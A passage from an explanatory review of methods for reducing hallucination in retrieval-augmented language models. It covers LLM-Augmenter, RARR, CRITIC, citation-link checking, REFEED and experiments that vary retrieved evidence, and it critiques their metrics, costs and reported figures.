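F1 exaggerates this gap because it penalises a chat model for answering in sentences. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) compared GPT-3.5, a model from the same family as ChatGPT, with a fine-tuned reader of the type Ma and colleagues used. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 had a lower F1 than the reader (22.5 against 60.2) but higher recall (66.8 against 60.6). Recall also agreed with people's judgments of correctness better than F1 did.

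The fine-tuned reader's F1 and recall were nearly equal in that comparison because it gives short answers. If the same is true of Ma and colleagues' system, its recall with ten pieces of evidence was around 47%, against 34% for LLM-Augmenter with five. ChatGPT was still behind, but by much less than the gap between 47.0 and 11.8. Peng and colleagues attribute the gap to poorer evidence and to ChatGPT's difficulty with concise answers and step-by-step reasoning.

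### Changing one part at a time

Peng and colleagues also varied parts of the system on the travel task, first comparing the fixed message with feedback that ChatGPT wrote about its own draft. KF1 was 37.4 with the fixed message, 37.1 with self-criticism, and 34.1 with no feedback. Either the more detailed criticism was no more useful than a generic complaint, or KF1 did not measure the difference. Later experiments on self-criticism test this more directly.

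Peng and colleagues tested whether feedback helped only by giving ChatGPT a second attempt. They had it write two drafts without feedback and kept the one that scored higher. KF1 rose only slightly, and much less than with feedback. Feedback therefore had an effect beyond that of a second attempt, although part of that effect was to make the answers longer. A neutral request to write more would have helped separate the effect of length from the rest.

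In another experiment, ChatGPT received feedback on every draft, including drafts that would have passed the check. This scored higher than giving no feedback, but it scored lower and used more calls to ChatGPT than giving feedback only when a draft failed. The check may have kept ChatGPT from making drafts worse when they were already close to the evidence.

In another experiment, ChatGPT was asked whether it needed outside knowledge, and it answered yes for 24% of the examples. Searching only in those cases gave a higher KF1 than never searching, but a lower one than always searching. Peng and colleagues conclude that a trained policy should learn when to search. However, they describe the travel dataset as consisting of queries that require the reviews and FAQs. If so, the correct rate was close to 100%, and ChatGPT failed to flag about three quarters of the cases in which it lacked the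 information.

For the same reason, a learned policy had little to learn from this dataset. Peng and colleagues trained a small T5 model to choose the next action. It overtook a random policy after about 600 practice dialogues and eventually reached a KF1 of about 37.5, compared with 37.4 for the hand-written rules, which always search. The training showed that a program can find a sensible sequence of steps from the reward alone. To beat the rules, it would have to skip unnecessary searches, and a fair test of that needs a mix of queries that do and don't require evidence.

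### The human comparison

Peng and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to compare replies from ChatGPT alone and from LLM-Augmenter in 948 travel examples. The workers judged on a five-point scale which reply sounded more useful and which speaker sounded more human. Peng and colleagues then reduced these ratings to wins, ties and losses.

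| Judgment | ChatGPT preferred | LLM-Augmenter preferred | Remainder (ties) | Agreement between workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More useful | 34.1% | 45.1% | 20.9% | 0.15 |
| More human | 30.9% | 35.2% | 33.9% | 0.07 |

In the paper's summary, Peng and colleagues give these figures as relative gains of 32.3% in usefulness and 12.9% in humanness. The usefulness figure is correct, since 45.07 is 32.3% more than 34.07, although it would be plainer to call it a lead of 11 percentage points. The humanness figure should be 13.9%, because 35.22 divided by 30.92 is 1.139. They repeated the 12.9% in their 2024 blog post.

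The two usefulness scores, 34.07 and 45.07, also appear in the paper's table of automatic scores for the same task, where 34.07 is the KF1 with retrieved evidence and 45.07 is the average answer length with feedback. This could be chance, but both numbers match to two decimal places, so there may have been a copying error. If so, the headline gain of 32.3% is wrong too.

The agreement figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions from individual ratings. The values here were 0.15 and 0.07, so one worker's preference for a reply did little to predict another's.

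Low agreement does not rule out a real average preference, because errors in individual judgments can cancel out over 948 examples. Peng and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant. It is less clear why the workers preferred LLM-Augmenter's answers, which were over 50% longer on average. People may find a longer answer more useful whether or not the evidence supports it. Most customers asking about the beer at The Nirala would presumably, and rightly, rather hear that reviewers disagree than read an apology.

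The workers chose which reply sounded more useful. Peng and colleagues describe usefulness as a measure of groundedness or hallucination, but a confident reply can sound useful even when its content is made up. The comparison was also between the whole system and ChatGPT without evidence, so it doesn't show whether people preferred the revised drafts to the first ones.

### Whether KF1 tracks hallucination

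The claim that LLM-Augmenter reduces hallucination in conversation therefore rests mainly on KF1. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* compared KF1 with human judgment. Graduate students read answers from four models alongside the passage each model had received, and marked whether the passage supported the answer fully, partly or not at all. Across 544 answers, KF1 had a correlation of −0.10 with their judgments, so a higher KF1 went with slightly less support, if anything. Recall of the evidence, which LLM-Augmenter's check used for the Wikipedia task, had a correlation of −0.14. The correlation was 0.50 for the share of the answer's words that appear in the passage, and 0.55 for GPT-4 acting as a judge.

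This is likely because a good answer uses only a small part of a passage, and leaving out the rest lowers its KF1. The result probably understates how well KF1 worked in Peng and colleagues' experiments. The 544 answers concerned passages of different lengths, and passage length strongly affects KF1. Peng and colleagues compared systems on the same examples, which removes that source of error but not the advantage of longer answers.

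A score that checks only whether an answer's claims are supported can favor answers that omit most of the relevant facts. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tested models on explanations of Formula 1 race strategy, using a complete record of the relevant facts. Among the leading models, the one with the highest share of supported claims covered only 46% of those facts, and the ranking of models changed once the score also required coverage. KF1 includes recall to discourage such minimal answers, but it rewards words from anywhere in the passage, including parts the user never asked about.

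A better test of KF1 as a check is to let it accept or reject answers, then grade those answers by a different measure. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) did this with FLAN, an openly released family of models, and graded its output against the annotated answers. On Natural Questions, a FLAN model with 3 billion weights had an F1 of 19.0 with retrieved evidence alone and 31.0 with the KF1 check added. With a small verifier trained to spot irrelevant passages and unsupported answers, the model's F1 reached 67.4. For the smallest FLAN model, the KF1 check added only 1.5 points.

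A crude count of shared words can thus filter out some wrong answers, even when the final grade does not depend on that count. The size of the gain is uncertain because the systems with a verifier could withhold answers, so some of the improvement may come from leaving out difficult questions. The comparison also tested the check, not LLM-Augmenter's feedback message.

Baek and colleagues found that the most common errors came from irrelevant passages, which KF1 cannot detect. For example, one question asked when Taylor Swift's first album came out, and the retriever found a passage about *1989*, her fifth album. The model answered with that album's release date, October 27, 2014, which is eight years too late even though every word of the answer is in the passage.

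### What a direct test would need

Peng and colleagues changed one component at a time on the same examples, so their experiments can show which components changed the scores. They did not measure how far hallucination fell, because they did not count unsupported statements. It can't be inferred from the Wikipedia scores either, since an invented answer and "Unknown" both get zero. A system could raise its overall F1 while inventing answers to some questions it had previously answered with "Unknown".

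The experiments also included no deliberately false evidence and no set of questions that the available evidence could not answer. In those cases, a rule that pushes answers toward the evidence could do harm.

In a direct test, raters would see the evidence and mark which statements it supports, in first and revised drafts of similar length. People can make that judgment fairly consistently. The graduate students who judged support for the 2023 comparison of scores agreed 86% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.71, where 1 is perfect.

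## Experiments on other systems that check and revise answers

LLM-Augmenter searches before the model writes its first draft. Other systems search while the model is writing or after it has finished. The timing affects which errors a system can correct.

Suppose a user asks who is mayor of the town where a certain novelist was born. The question doesn't name the town, so a search for its exact words may find the novelist's page but miss the mayor's. A program that searches while writing the answer can find the town first and then look up its mayor. But if it picks the wrong town, every later search will be about the wrong place. Huang (2026) notes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that the result can be a coherent answer about the wrong subject. A program that waits for a complete draft has more to search with, since the draft names both a town and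 a mayor, but the draft also contains more unsupported guesses, which can misdirect the search.

### RARR: editing a finished passage

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, start from a passage that a language model has already written. Their program looks for evidence about the passage, changes what the evidence contradicts and tries to leave the rest alone. It does most of this by prompting PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, in five steps:

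1. **Questions.** PaLM reads the passage and writes questions that cover everything in it that needs checking. The program repeats this three times and pools the questions.
2. **Search.** The program sends each question to Google, takes five web pages and cuts them into snippets of four sentences. It keeps the snippet that a separate relevance model scores highest.
3. **Agreement.** For each question, PaLM states the answer that the passage implies and the answer that the snippet implies, then decides whether they agree.
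4. **Editing.** If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words at fault and rewrites the passage with as few changes as possible. The program rejects very large edits.
5. **Report.** The program attaches up to five snippets as evidence for the final text.

One worked example in the prompts is a passage about how breathing alternates between the nostrils. In the passage, the switch happens every 45 minutes during sleep, but the retrieved article gives an average of about two hours. The edit changes only "45 minutes" to "2 hours."

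To choose the snippets for the report, the program tries every set A of up to five and keeps the one with the highest

Cover(A) = Σᵢ max S(qᵢ, e), with the maximum taken over the snippets e in A

Here S(qᵢ, e) is the relevance of snippet e to question qᵢ. Only the most relevant snippet for each question counts, so a second snippet on the same point adds little, and the report tends to cover many points.

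Gao and colleagues judged the results on two measures. **Attribution** is the share of sentences that the report fully supports, according to human raters. **Preservation** measures how much of the original survives:

preservation = intent × max(1 − edits/length, 0)

"Intent" is 1 if a rater finds that the revision completely keeps the purpose of the original, and 0 otherwise. "Edits" is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns the original into the revision, and "length" is the number of characters in the original.

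A passage about an Indian pay commission shows why both attribution and preservation scores are necessary. The passage correctly named the commission's head and the year of its creation, but gave the year of its report as 2016 instead of 2015. RARR changed one character out of 131, for a preservation score of 0.99. EFEC, an older editing system trained on Wikipedia, cut the passage to one sentence about the commission's creation. That sentence was fully attributable, but it omitted the commission's head and its report, and its preservation score was zero. An editor could get perfect attribution by replacing every passage with whatever document the search returned, or perfect preservation by changing nothing.

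The table compares RARR with EFEC on 150 test passages of each kind. Both editors used the evidence that RARR found, and the "before" column gives the attribution of the unedited text with that evidence attached.

| Passages | Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% |
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 16.0% |
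| Step-by-step reasoning | RARR | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | EFEC | 24.5% | 51.7% | 6.0% |
| Replies in a dialogue | RARR | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% |
| Replies in a dialogue | EFEC | 13.2% | 48.7% | 39.7% |

RARR raised attribution by 7 to 15 points and kept the intent of at least 90% of the passages. The paper's text gives the largest gain as 13 points, but its table shows 15.1 for the dialogues. EFEC raised attribution more, largely by cutting passages down.

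RARR's evaluation comes close to the direct test that LLM-Augmenter lacked, since people judged support for each sentence before and after revision, and the small edits kept the two versions similar in length. Revision increased support, but the evidence still fully supported fewer than half the sentences. Some of the remaining sentences, such as "I agree", needed no evidence, but many did. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until they judged every sentence attributable, the preservation score was still 88%, so modest edits could have fixed far more than RARR did.

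One reason is that RARR edits only when it finds a disagreement. If the search returns nothing relevant to a false claim, the claim stays. But the agreement step also prevents errors. Without it, PaLM revised the text in response to every snippet, and on factual answers an automatic measure of attribution fell from 54.9 to 50.6. One passage said that ocean currents had brought a species of starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The snippet said only that ships' ballast water is a major route for invasive marine species, but PaLM rewrote the passage to say that ballast water had brought the starfish.

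The wording of the search also matters, because a query that contains a claim tends to find pages that make the same claim, whether or not it is true. One passage claimed that California produces more peaches than any other state. When the program searched for that sentence, it found an article that repeated the claim. When it searched for "Which state produces the most peaches?", it found a newer article, which said that South Carolina had overtaken California.

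Gao and colleagues also tested whether the revised passages led to correct answers. They had PaLM extract a short answer from each factual passage, and accuracy was about 5% higher after RARR's edits. For the reasoning passages, which had to support a yes-or-no answer, accuracy fell with every editor they tried, by up to 2.6%. One passage stated that Homer Simpson has five fingers on a hand and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged. In another passage, RARR changed a television series' original network from NBC to MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, because the search had found MeTV's page for the series.

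### CRITIC: searching for faults in an answer

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, put the search inside a loop that can run several times. In outline:

```
y = LLM(question)
repeat up to n times:
    c = critique(question, y, search)
    if c finds no fault: return y
    y = LLM(question, y, c)
return y
```

To write the critique c in CRITIC, the model considers whether the answer is plausible and true, and writes a Google query to check. The program returns up to 400 characters from the top page. The model can then search again or give its verdict. LLM-Augmenter accepts or rejects a draft by counting shared words, whereas in CRITIC the model that wrote the answer also judges it, using the search results.

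Gou and colleagues tested the loop on 500 questions from each of three datasets. They allowed at most three rounds of correction and stopped early if the answer stayed the same twice in a row. The datasets were AmbigNQ, a version of Natural Questions that accepts several answers when a question is ambiguous; TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions; and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The table gives F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, for the early 2023 version of ChatGPT.

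| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no search | 64.3 | 79.2 | 42.8 |
| Vote among ten answers, no search | 65.4 | 81.3 | 47.0 |
| First answer, then critique without search | 67.3 | 79.9 | 46.1 |
| First answer, then critique with search | 74.9 | 81.7 | 52.9 |
| The same, but revising only wrong answers | 79.9 | 86.6 | 56.9 |
| First answer with search | 64.8 | 69.8 | 50.2 |
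| First answer with search, then critique with search | 72.2 | 81.8 | 50.0 |

On AmbigNQ, revision with search gained 10.6 points, compared with 3.0 for revision without it, so most of the gain came from the evidence. With text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, critiques without search made no difference on average. On TriviaQA, the full loop gained only 2.5 points, while a simple vote among ten answers gained 2.1 without evidence. Measuring the gain from extra calls alone would help show how much of a loop's improvement comes from its evidence.

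The figure of 79.9 for AmbigNQ comes from an experiment in which Gou and colleagues used the answer key to revise only the wrong answers. A deployed system could not do this because it has no answer key, but the comparison is still useful because it shows how much revision harms correct answers. Counting only exact matches, the full loop got 62.0% right and the version with the key got 69.6%. If the two versions treated wrong answers alike, then in about 38 of the 500 cases the model had a right answer at some point and changed it to a wrong one.

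The last two rows matter most to someone building on a current assistant, which probably searches before it answers. In these rows, ChatGPT first answered using ReAct, a method that alternates between reasoning and searching. Revision then raised its score on AmbigNQ from 64.8 to 72.2 but lowered it slightly on HotpotQA, from 50.2 to 50.0. Its TriviaQA score rose by 12 points, but most of that gain only recovered the 9.4 points ReAct had lost compared with answering without search. Text-davinci-003 did improve on HotpotQA, from 47.9 to 50.2. A second look at the evidence can therefore help a system that has already searched, but these results aren't enough to predict when it will.

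Gou and colleagues also compared using critiques to revise wrong answers with having ChatGPT answer again from scratch several times and keeping the best result. Both methods used the answer key. The exact-match rate was 3.3 points higher with critiques across the three datasets, but on TriviaQA the fresh attempts did slightly better, at 82.0% against 80.9%.

### Checking that cited pages exist

RARR and CRITIC both depend on a language model to judge evidence, and that judgment can be wrong. Checking whether a cited web page exists is much easier. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents urlhealth, a tool that does this in 83 lines of code.

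They first measured the problem on about 23,000 web addresses that ten search-connected systems had cited in response to 100 research tasks. When a page failed to load, they looked for a past copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. If there was no copy, they counted the address as invented, since it had probably never existed. The share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the "deep research" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searches in many steps and writes a long report. The share of addresses that were dead for any reason, including pages that had once existed, ranged from 5.4% to 18.5%.

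Rao and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, partly because they did not count a page as dead if it blocked their automated requests. But the archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages may be real pages that it never copied.

For four OpenAI models, none of the dead links had an archived copy. A search engine with an old index should return some pages that have since disappeared, so these models may have made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results. OpenAI's deep research system had more dead links than any of the four, but about two thirds of its dead links had once worked.

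In a second experiment, three newer models answered 435 questions written by experts. Each model could run urlhealth on its own citations and revise them over several rounds.

| Model | Dead links without the checker | Dead links with it | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.1 |

These are much larger proportional improvements than those of RARR or CRITIC, probably because the check is simple and its result shows exactly which link is at fault. The figures are somewhat uncertain, though. A breakdown by category in the same paper lists 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links as dead links that had once worked and another 1.8% as links that probably never existed. A total of 2.4% would still be a large drop from 16.0%. The checker also could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked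 it. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclassified links from their earlier survey in a real browser, 11% were dead.

An accurate checker is of little use if the model can't act on its results. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, had the same checker and did much worse. It ran the check but then proposed the links that had just failed, in one case for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were dead.

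The test checks only whether a cited page exists, not whether it supports the claim. A model could pass by citing a working page about the wrong drug, or by replacing a dead link to an article with the journal's home page. A model with a low rate of dead links can therefore still have a high rate of unsupported statements, which may even be harder to notice with fewer dead links to warn readers.

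### Other points at which to check

FLARE, from 2023, searches for evidence while the model is writing. The model drafts one sentence, and if any word in it has a low probability, the program runs a search and has the model rewrite the sentence. Like REPLUG, FLARE needs access to the model's probabilities.

Chain-of-Verification, also from 2023, checks its answers without searching. According to *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025), the model drafts an answer, writes questions about the facts in the draft, answers each question separately, and revises the draft to match the answers.

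REFEED, from *Improving Language Models via Plug-and-Play Retrieval Feedback* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), has the model write a short first answer, searches with the question and that answer together, and has the model answer again with the ten best documents in the prompt. A more recent system, from *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), starts from answers that already used retrieval and repairs them claim by claim.

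| System | When the program searches | How it corrects the draft | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | During the draft | Rewrites a sentence that contains an improbable word | A model can assign high probability to a false statement |
| Chain-of-Verification | Never | Revises to match the model's answers to its own questions | The draft and the check rely on the same memory |
| REFEED | After the first answer | Answers again with documents about the question and the answer | A wrong first answer can mislead the search, and a right one can still bring in misleading documents |
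| Claim-by-claim repair (2026) | Before the draft | Deletes, replaces or rewrites unsupported claims | The measured benefit depends on the model that judges it |

Yu and colleagues compared REFEED with ordinary one-pass retrieval. On Natural Questions, text-davinci-003 answered 29.9% of questions exactly right without retrieval, 31.7% with one-pass retrieval and 39.6% with REFEED. With Codex and a few solved examples in the prompt, the three figures were 41.6%, 43.9% and 46.4%, so REFEED's lead over one-pass retrieval shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5. About half of that smaller lead depended on sampling several first answers, which requires more calls to the model.

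Including the draft answer in the search query can help even when the draft is wrong. Asked when the film *Deadpool 2* came out, text-davinci-003 answered June 1, 2018, the date the studio had originally planned. A search that included this date found a passage giving both it and the actual release date, May 18. But the same method can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The model correctly dated the third season of *Grace and Frankie* to March 24, 2017, but the search then returned a passage listing the dates of several seasons, and the model switched to the date of the fourth. With one-pass retrieval, the answer had stayed correct.

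To limit such damage, REFEED keeps the first answer if the model gave it a higher probability than the revised one. With Codex, this rule added an average of 0.8 points across three question sets. Other studies have started to count the damage. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) studies a system that checks each claim in a finished draft against European heart-disease guidelines, and lists 17 instances of harm from corrections.

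In the 2026 claim-by-claim repair experiment, the measured improvement depended heavily on the judge. Three language models judged the same answers before and after rewriting. The share of answers judged hallucinatory fell by 28.4 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 20.9 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma. All three drops were statistically significant, but a builder would make very different decisions depending on which judge they used.

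That study also showed the trade-off that led Gao and colleagues to measure preservation. All three judges found less hallucination when the program deleted unsupported claims than when it rewrote them, but deletion also removed supported details that were in the same claim as unsupported ones. When the program replaced claims with sentences from the source, the new sentences could be supported but irrelevant. In one restaurant review, it replaced a claim about the atmosphere with a sentence about the menu.

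### The cost and delay of extra calls

A revision loop takes longer mainly because it calls the language model more often. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) timed a fixed retrieval pipeline and found that the language model's work, rewriting the query and writing the answer, took nearly all of the time, while the search took at most 5%.

If a passage leads RARR to six different questions and the evidence disagrees with the passage on two of them, PaLM runs three times to write the questions, six times to test agreement and twice to edit. That makes 11 calls to revise a passage that may have taken one call to write. The agreement tests must run one after another because each uses the passage as edited so far.

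*FastDC* (2026) follows RARR's workflow but reuses the parts of the old text that don't change. In one example, the old text gives 1997 as the year a museum opened, but the evidence gives 1998. The program proposes the old wording several words at a time, and the model accepts the words it would have written anyway and replaces only the year. This is faster than generating every word in turn, but it requires control over how the model generates text. *EAVer* (2026) found that programs that check long answers claim by claim often waste searches by retrieving the same evidence repeatedly, with queries that differ only in wording.

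Some systems let the model control how many searches it runs, an approach called agentic retrieval. Ferrazzi and colleagues compared this approach with a fixed pipeline and found that agentic retrieval took 1.5 times as long on average and used 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and providers usually charge by the token. The model searched again in only 10% of cases, and about half of the documents from the new search were the same as before.

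Using more tokens can still be worthwhile if the first search often fails. On BRIGHT, a set of difficult search problems, *AgenticRAG* (2026) used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search, but its score for ranking a relevant document first rose from 8.4% to 49.6%. On questions about long financial filings, it used 7.8 times as many tokens as a single search.

Extra rounds seem to bring diminishing returns. Gou and colleagues got most of CRITIC's improvement within two or three rounds. In *RVR* (2026), a program searched for documents, had a model (the verifier) select the useful ones, and used these to search again. Results stopped improving after the second round, but when the researchers used the answer key to select documents instead, they kept improving through all five. The verifier had been picking documents that repeated what it already had, so a better verifier would have helped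 more than another round.

A fair test of revision would let a model with one-pass retrieval use as much computation as a draft-revision loop, whether to read more passages, reason for longer or write several answers. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, testing repeated retrieval on chemistry questions that need up to four linked facts. In one condition, the model received exactly the right passages all at once. In another, it had to find its own evidence in up to five searches, writing a provisional answer after each one before deciding what to look for next.

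The model was more accurate with repeated searches than with perfect evidence. The loop may have helped only by letting the model write more before answering, so Astaraki and colleagues added a third condition, in which the model got the perfect evidence and was told to reason step by step. The table gives accuracy, with average output tokens in brackets.

| Model | Perfect evidence | Perfect evidence and reasoning | Repeated searches |
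|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% (10) | 78.1% (262) | 82.0% (449) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.1% (30) | 81.5% (910) | 84.5% (715) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 73.3% (715) | 83.2% (2,134) | 86.1% (4,309) |

Reasoning alone closed about four fifths of the gap. Without the middle column, the loop would appear to give GPT-4o an advantage of 26 points, but a single prompt achieved all but 4 of them. The remaining lead of 3 to 4 points may be real, since the standard version of Claude did better with repeated searches while writing fewer tokens. However, the table counts only output tokens. The loop also had the model read ten or more passages at every step, compared with at most about four in the other conditions, so the total computation was far from equal.

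*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) counted both input and output tokens, although its tasks involved no retrieval. On a set of mathematics problems, a program that checked selected answers reached 76.3% accuracy at an average of 7,104 tokens per problem. Letting the model write a longer first answer reached 76.0% with 5,124 tokens and no second call. On a test of common sense, checking every answer turned 5.9% of them from right to wrong. A retrieval loop might do better, because longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. But the same comparison is easy to run, and builders should run it before paying for a second call on every question.

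## Experiments that vary the evidence

When a system that retrieves evidence gives a wrong answer, the evidence may be poor, or the model may have used good evidence badly. Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the model the same and changing the evidence it receives. They have tried text that lacks the answer, useful passages mixed with useless ones, passages that contradict what the model learned in training, and false passages.

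### Evidence that lacks the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. Under the paper's formal definition, a question has sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in that context.

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate this with a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A text that places the room at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is sufficient. A text that explains why web servers return the error is insufficient, even though it is on the right subject and a retriever may well rank it highly. The CERN text counts as sufficient even though its story appears to be a legend, because the definition doesn't require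 the text to be true.

Evidence can also be insufficient because it is ambiguous. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. The evidence becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 question-context pairs, then recorded whether each model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or abstained.

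| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Abstained, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

All four models abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient context, but three of them gave wrong answers to more than a third of those questions. There were only 52 such questions, so each answer changes a model's rate by about two percentage points.

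For larger tests, Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label the contexts, after it had matched the human labels 93% of the time. Context was often insufficient. In MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts, the dataset's own supporting snippets were insufficient for 55.4% of the sampled questions.

More worryingly, insufficient text may be worse than none. Rashtchian and Juan, who also worked on the original study, report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. But the first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those for which the supplied text was insufficient, and these were probably harder.

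Mistral 7B, a small open model, provides a fairer comparison because Joren and colleagues report its results with and without retrieval on the same 500 questions. On MuSiQue, retrieval reduced its wrong answers from 63.6% to 59.4% and its abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8%. On HotpotQA, wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. Mistral already guessed at most questions without retrieval, so retrieval had less room to increase its wrong answers than it would in a model that abstains readily. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without retrieved text but on only 18.6% with it. Some of those new answers were correct, so the drop in abstentions is not in itself a fault.

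A model that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would withhold many correct answers, because the leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly in the larger tests. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, sometimes the text supplied a missing step, and sometimes they guessed right on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and abstained when the combined score was low. This raised accuracy by 2% to 10% on the questions the models answered.

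Another response is to search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a program that breaks a question into parts and keeps searching until it has sufficient context. LLM-Augmenter has no such step, and its check can reject an abstention even when the text lacks the answer.

### Irrelevant and conflicting search results

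A web search often returns the right page along with outdated, mistaken or irrelevant ones. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Seal-Hard, a set of 254 questions that produce such results. The hardest 111 form a subset called Seal-0. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller versions and Llama 4 Scout failed each of these 111 questions in all of 10 to 15 attempts.

| Model | Seal-Hard without search | Seal-Hard with search |
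|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 63.8% |

The OpenAI models in the table used ChatGPT's own search. For DeepSeek-R1, a program put Google results into the prompt, which is closer to what LLM-Augmenter does. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 15.0% to 20.5% with ChatGPT's search, but fell slightly, to 14.6%, when a program put Google results into its prompt. Pasting search results into a prompt may therefore produce less accurate answers than using an assistant's built-in search.

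DeepSeek-R1 lost the most accuracy on questions it could have answered from memory. Its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, but rose from zero to 5.4% on questions about 2025. The size of the overall fall is uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper shows accuracy falling from 19.3% to 15.4%. But earlier research, cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), found a similar effect. In over 60% of cases, six models dropped an answer they had previously given once a passage preceded the question, whether or not the passage was relevant.

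Pham and colleagues conclude that uniformly unhelpful results do more harm than conflicting ones. Their figures for DeepSeek-R1 barely support this, since its accuracy fell by 11.8 points with unhelpful results and 11.1 points with conflicting ones.

Newer models have higher scores on Seal-0. GPT-5 with search reached 43.2%. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Seal-0* page listed Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 57.4% and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.5-27B at 47.2%. The page covers only six models, so other models may have scored higher. Some of the improvement may be due to leaked answers, since the questions have been public since 2025 and a model with search could find them.

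Five researchers with access to Google and 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 Seal-Hard questions, and the best of them scored 64.0%. A model can therefore score well below 100% without searching worse than a person.

Pham and colleagues measured the effect of irrelevant passages directly by giving models one document that answered the question, along with 12, 20 or 30 others that looked relevant but didn't help. The table shows accuracy when the useful document came first.

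| Model | 12 distractors | 20 distractors | 30 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 32.7% | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 10.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The useful document was in the prompt every time, so the retriever can't have caused these losses. GPT-4.1 mini, the newest of the three models, lost only about three points as the number of distractors rose from 12 to 30.

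### Passages that contradict the model's memory

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between a passage and the model's memory from conflicts between passages. Search results can produce both at once. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) isolated conflicts with memory by giving the model a single passage and changing one fact in it by increasing amounts.

One experiment used 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contained the answer. The researchers asked each question without the passage to see what the model answered from memory, then with the correct passage, and then with versions in which the answer had been changed. For most numerical answers, they multiplied the number by factors from 0.1 to 10. They moved years by up to a century, and changed names slightly, substantially or absurdly, so that Bob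 Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

One question is about the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The original passage gives 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the passage. With the passage, it answered as follows.

| Dose in the passage | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
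| 30 mg (the original) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

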